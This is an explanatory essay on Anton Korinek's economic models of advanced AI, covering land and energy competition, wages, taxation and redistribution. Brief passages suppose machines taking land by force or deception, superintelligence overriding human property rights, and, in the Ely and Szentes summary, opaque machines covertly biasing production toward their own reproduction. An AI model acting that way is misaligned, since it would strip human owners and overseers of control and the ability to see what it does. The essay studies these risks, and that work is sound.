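Impatience is the stronger reason humans could lose. A plot of land that brings in $100 a year is worth $2,000 to a human who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and $5,000 to an AI agent that discounts it at 2 percent. Both gain if the human sells for $3,000. But if the human then spends the money, their children inherit neither the land nor the $3,000. After enough such sales, humans own nothing, even though no one was cheated.

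A higher bid for land does less harm by itself. If a machine can earn more from a plot, the landowner can lease it out at a higher rent, or sell it and buy something else that pays as well. Landowners lose this income only if they sell the land and spend the proceeds. Poverty can force them to do so, and falling wages would make such sales more common among people who own little.

Machines might also take land by force or by outwitting people, and then it would not matter whether humans wanted to sell.

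### Three remedies

In his September 2018 slides, Korinek proposes three policies for the long run. The one that follows most directly from the example is a human "reservation", where people own land they may not sell to machines. Owners who live off their land are not hurt when its price rises. Energy is different because people use it up, so Korinek and Stiglitz would give humans permanent rights to a regular supply.

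The reservation could be fairly small. With A_m at 16, humans would need only 13 percent of the land to sustain their original population of 1. But the ban would also have to cover arrangements that amount to a sale, such as a 99-year lease paid in advance, and it would not help people who start without land. The history of Native American reservations is not encouraging, since the US government later divided much of that land into plots that owners could sell, and Native Americans lost a great deal of it.

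A second policy would pay everyone a subsistence income that rises with the prices of land and energy. The payments would have to follow the cost of essentials, because an ordinary consumer price index can hide increases in what poor households pay. Suppose the average household spends half its budget on food and housing, which then double in price, and half on manufactured goods, which become almost free. The index would show almost no inflation, but a poor household that spent four-fifths of its budget on food and housing would need about 60 percent more money to buy the same things. The payments would also depend on a government able and willing to keep collecting the money, whereas landowners have an asset of their own.

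The third policy is to steer technology, for example toward tools that make people more productive. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this can work permanently. If it is possible to build a machine that does all human work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to replace workers with it. Korinek and Stiglitz thought stopping AI altogether looked no easier, since progress might have to end well short of general AI, and a graduate student in a garage might build it anyway.

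Steering seems more promising when it targets people's needs rather than their earnings. If new farming or building methods halved each person's subsistence requirement, the share of land needed to sustain the example's original population would fall from 13 to 6 percent.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that their proposals for protecting human resources assume that superintelligent machines will not override property rights. They note that the people who control property have not always been the most intelligent, and that humans could threaten to switch off machines that were only somewhat smarter. But if the gap in intelligence became too large, they write, humans could no more enforce their rights than a two-year-old could against adults. A two-year-old can own a house only because other adults enforce the child's claim, and humans in that position would need machines willing to do the same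 for them.

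## How the idea carried into later economics of advanced AI

In his later work, Korinek kept most of the model's economics but usually dropped its most unusual feature, that machines have needs and property of their own. Machines can still do human work, and the economy can still make more of them, but they usually belong to people. In 2025 he began to return to machines that use resources for themselves.

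### Machines as owned capital

The more conventional version is as old as the original. Before the Malthusian speculation at the end of their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz set out a model of what they call worker-replacing technology:

Y = F(K, H + M)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, H is human labor, and M is machine labor. Doubling all the inputs doubles output. Adding H and M makes them perfect substitutes, as in the economy with two populations. But here M has no growth function or subsistence level, and machines own nothing. Investors build machines when doing so is profitable and collect the income the machines generate. The model takes the number of people as given, so lower wages make people poorer but do not reduce the population.

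In an illustrative economy with 100 units of capital (K) and 100 workers (H), output is the square root of K × (H + M), where M is the number of machines. Without machines, output is 100 and the wage is 0.5, so workers and capital owners receive 50 each. If investors add 300 machines, output doubles to 200, but the wage falls to 0.25. Workers then receive 25, capital owners 100, and the machines' owners 75.

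Korinek and Stiglitz prove that one additional machine costs existing labor exactly as much as it gains for capital. With constant returns, the pay of labor and capital uses up all output:

(H + M) F_L + K F_K = F

F_L and F_K are the marginal products of labor and capital. Differentiating with respect to M and cancelling F_L from both sides leaves

(H + M) F_LL + K F_KL = 0

The first term is the loss to existing labor and the second is the gain to capital. In the example, the first machine shifts about 0.25 from workers as a group to capital owners. Those owners did nothing to earn the gain, so a government could tax it and compensate workers without discouraging anyone, provided it can tell old capital from new.

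In the long run, the higher return attracts more investment in capital. Once capital reaches 400, the wage is back at 0.5 and workers again earn 50, now out of 400 in output. With 9,900 machines and 10,000 units of capital, they still earn 50, but this is only half a percent of output. Labor's share can therefore approach zero without wages falling.

If the other input is land, its supply can't grow. With 100 units of land and 9,900 machines, the wage drops to 0.05, while landowners' income rises from 50 to 500. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers can lose even when every input to production is reproducible, because they also need land to live on. If rich landowners take the homes near a city's center, workers have to move farther out and spend more time commuting. But if land is hard to replace and takes a growing share of income, inventors have more reason to look for ways to use less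 of it.

The reassuring case also depends on the price of machines. The wage in the example returns to 0.5 only if a machine costs as much as a unit of ordinary capital. If the machine's price falls to a quarter of that, investors buy machines until there are four units of labor for every unit of capital, and the wage settles at 0.25 even though nothing is in fixed supply.

### Phasing out work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) distinguish between perfectly substitutable and economically redundant labor, which people often confuse. Labor is perfectly substitutable if enough additional machines could make up for the loss of every worker. It is economically redundant only if the machines that replace a person cost less than that person needs to live. If a robot could do any job but cost $1 million a year, labor would be perfectly substitutable,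 but hardly anyone would be economically redundant.

By this definition, people in the earlier example are already redundant at the human maximum, even though land income supports more of them than before machines existed.

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a society should divide work and income in these conditions. They assume a planner who wants to maximize total well-being and can share out what machines produce. The planner gives more work to people who are more productive. As machine income rises or the value of human work falls, the planner lets people stop working, beginning with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. For example, if people value an hour of free time at $20, someone who produces $15 an hour should stop working and someone who produces $40 should continue. If everyone becomes rich enough to value the hour at $50, both should stop. Many welfare systems instead push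 people with low productivity to work.

The result depends on people receiving income from the machines. Without that income, Korinek and Juelfs describe a case in which a person with too little productivity and too little other income dies. They recommend widely shared capital ownership or an unconditional basic income, and expect some people to keep working because they enjoy it. They also argue that generous payments help those who still work, because wages rise when fewer people look for jobs. This benefit would disappear once machines could do the same jobs at a fixed cost, because employers would never pay people more than the machines cost.

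### Wages that rise before they collapse

The models so far jump straight to machines that can do everything. Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the path there. They divide work into tasks of different computational complexity and assume that AI can perform more complex tasks each year. Korinek summarizes their four scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*:

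| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit | rise steadily, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | AI passes the upper limit within 20 years | rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | AI passes the upper limit within 5 years | begin to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but there is no upper limit | collapse, then recover |

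Wages can rise at first because the tasks still done by humans limit production. A builder whose paperwork and planning are automated can finish more houses, so each hour of the builder's work becomes more valuable. Further automation lowers wages by pushing displaced workers into a shrinking set of tasks, while investment in capital that complements those tasks raises wages. Wages can fall even if AI never takes over every task. In a simulation Korinek showed in a December 2025 lecture, wages began to fall when AI had automated about 80 percent of tasks.

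The results depend most on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, workers eventually earn the same as the computing power that could replace them, while output in the baseline AGI scenario grows 18 percent a year. If there isn't, wages can recover even from a severe collapse. Early wage data may not show which case holds, since wages also rise at first in the baseline AGI scenario.

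### Back to a world where labor is reproducible

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* also places the possible collapse in a longer history. In the Malthusian economy described earlier, people could multiply but land could not, so additional workers had little economic value. In the industrial economy, Y = A · F(K, L), capital multiplied much faster than people did. Labor became the bottleneck, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. With AGI, the equation becomes

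Y = A · F(K, L + M)

and the economy can reproduce labor again, this time by building machines.

Korinek concludes that wages will fall as machines accumulate, but this doesn't follow from his equation alone. The equation has the same form as his model with Stiglitz, where wages can hold steady if capital keeps pace, and improvements in technology, A, would even raise them. Wages would fall only if machines became cheap relative to other capital or multiplied faster than it, or if some input stayed scarce. Later in the paper, Korinek discusses scarce inputs, including land, energy and raw materials, and suggests that high land prices might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth.

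The paper cites *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* only once, for the point that demand may shift from human consumption to investment in AI. It leaves out the competition between populations and instead treats the distribution of income as the main problem. Korinek proposes giving workers a small share of the growing output, which would leave everyone better off. That solution suits an economy where the machines' owners are people a government can tax.

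### Taxing machines that act for themselves

In his December 2025 lecture, Korinek again said that a machine-run economy is possible. Such an economy would be hard to tax, a problem he takes up in recent work with Lee Lockwood. Most governments now rely heavily on taxing labor. If AI displaces workers, Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely on consumption taxes instead, since people would still spend whatever income they had. But if autonomous AI systems come to use most of what the economy produces, human spending would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the accumulation of AI.

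They treat that tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose a stock of AI capital worth 100 grows by 10 percent a year before tax. If a government takes 10 percent of the stock each year, it gets 10 every year. If it takes 3 percent, it gets only 3 at first, but more than 10 a year after about 18 years. The best rate depends on how patient people are. Impatience led humans to sell their land in the original model, and here it leads them to tax too much too early. The tax works only if the government can still collect it from systems that control most of the economy.

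### An AI economy beside the human one

In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026, Korinek presented a "human economy" and an "AI economy" developing in parallel. He listed self-reproducing and self-improving machines as two ways AI could speed up growth. In the 2018 model, these would correspond to a larger machine population and more work from each machine. The keynote's tone is more hopeful than that of the 2018 model, and its closing slides show a much more prosperous human economy "if things go well".

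The division also gives him a better way to measure machines than his 2018 exercise with the national accounts. With Patrick McKelvey, he draws a boundary around all AI-related activity and treats the energy and chips that cross it as imports from the human economy. Data centers' electricity, which the national accounts don't separate from companies' other costs, then appears as a purchase by the AI economy. An abstract on the Bank of Canada's author page for Anton Korinek describes the resulting measure as "AI GDP". It covers running and developing AI, and adjusts for improvements in algorithms.

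In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek said that AI production has, by some measures, been growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, or more than 20-fold. He put growth in AI investment at a factor of 2.5. The difference suggests that much of the growth in production reflects better and cheaper AI rather than more spending, as in the fast-growing machine economy he described in 2018. The production measure also includes AI that people own and use for their own purposes, so its rapid growth would not show that machines were becoming independent.

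Korinek now works for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and is one of the companies whose growth he is measuring. It hired him to lead research on how transformative AI could change economic activity. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* reported the move in March 2026 and noted that he is on leave from the University of Virginia. In his keynote slides, he states that the views are his own. The job can't have shaped the Malthusian model or most of the work on falling wages, which predate it, but it is a reason to read his newer forecasts with some care.

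Korinek wrote a paper on automating AI research with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden. According to Cole, it finds that full automation could set off explosive growth in as little as three years.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more conventional approach, treating AI as part of a single stock of capital whose owners collect the returns. AI affects only cognitive work in the model, because advances in robotics are left out. The paper credits Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis of worker-replacing technology as one of its foundations.

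In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, or about $44.4 trillion instead of $33.6 trillion in the chart in Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work, and labor receives 45 percent of all income instead of 60. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) points out the more comforting result that total labor income barely changes, because 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger is about the same as 60 percent of the original.

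The total includes a large shift in wages between workers. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher. Cheaper cognitive work makes the physical work that goes with it more valuable, so the same change that lowers an accountant's wages raises an electrician's. The electrician's gain depends on robots not learning to do the job, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model omits robotics. The model also cannot produce the research-driven explosion that Korinek described to Cole, because it leaves out some of the feedback between AI and research. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

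They also explain that in standard models the long-run gains from new technology go entirely to labor, because investors can always build more capital. In the 2018 model, the gains go to land. In both cases, the gains go to whatever the economy can't make more of. So long-run wages depend more on whether human labor remains scarce than on how productive AI becomes.

### Other accounts of AI as an economic actor

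Other researchers have modelled or described AI systems that act in the economy. Their conclusions sometimes resemble Korinek's, but this resemblance alone does not show that they drew on his model.

The later work closest in spirit to Korinek's model is *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In their model, profit-seeking firms use machines to help run production, including the production of more machines. Some machines bias production toward making more of their own kind. Firms would avoid these machines if they could see the bias perfectly, but when machines are not fully transparent, the biased ones can spread and human consumption can collapse.

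Even a small growth advantage can turn a small minority of biased machines into half of the total if it lasts. Suppose 1 percent of machines are biased and their number increases by 10 percent a year, while the number of other machines increases by 5 percent. The two groups would be equal in size after about a century. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that nobody notices in the meantime.

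In Korinek's model, people lose because machines bid up the price of land and energy, and people are safe as long as they keep enough of both. In Ely and Szentes's model, people can lose even if land is not scarce and machines have no property rights. People can own every machine and still lose if they cannot tell what the machines are doing with the output. A human "reservation" would not solve that problem, but better methods for inspecting AI systems might. Ely and Szentes's argument could also explain Korinek's "agency rents", the gains that machines withhold from their owners.

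In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh expect that AI agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little supervision may spread through the economy within a decade, and ask what institutions markets would then need. Korinek's model leaves most of that question open. It takes the division of land between humans and machines as given, although that division would depend on whether the law let AI agents own property or keep what they earned.

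Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), question whether people could keep their property. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part in public life. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any machine trying to seize power. At Korinek's human maximum, people live mostly on land income while machines do much of the work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would find it hard to keep their land, because the government protecting it would have little need of them.
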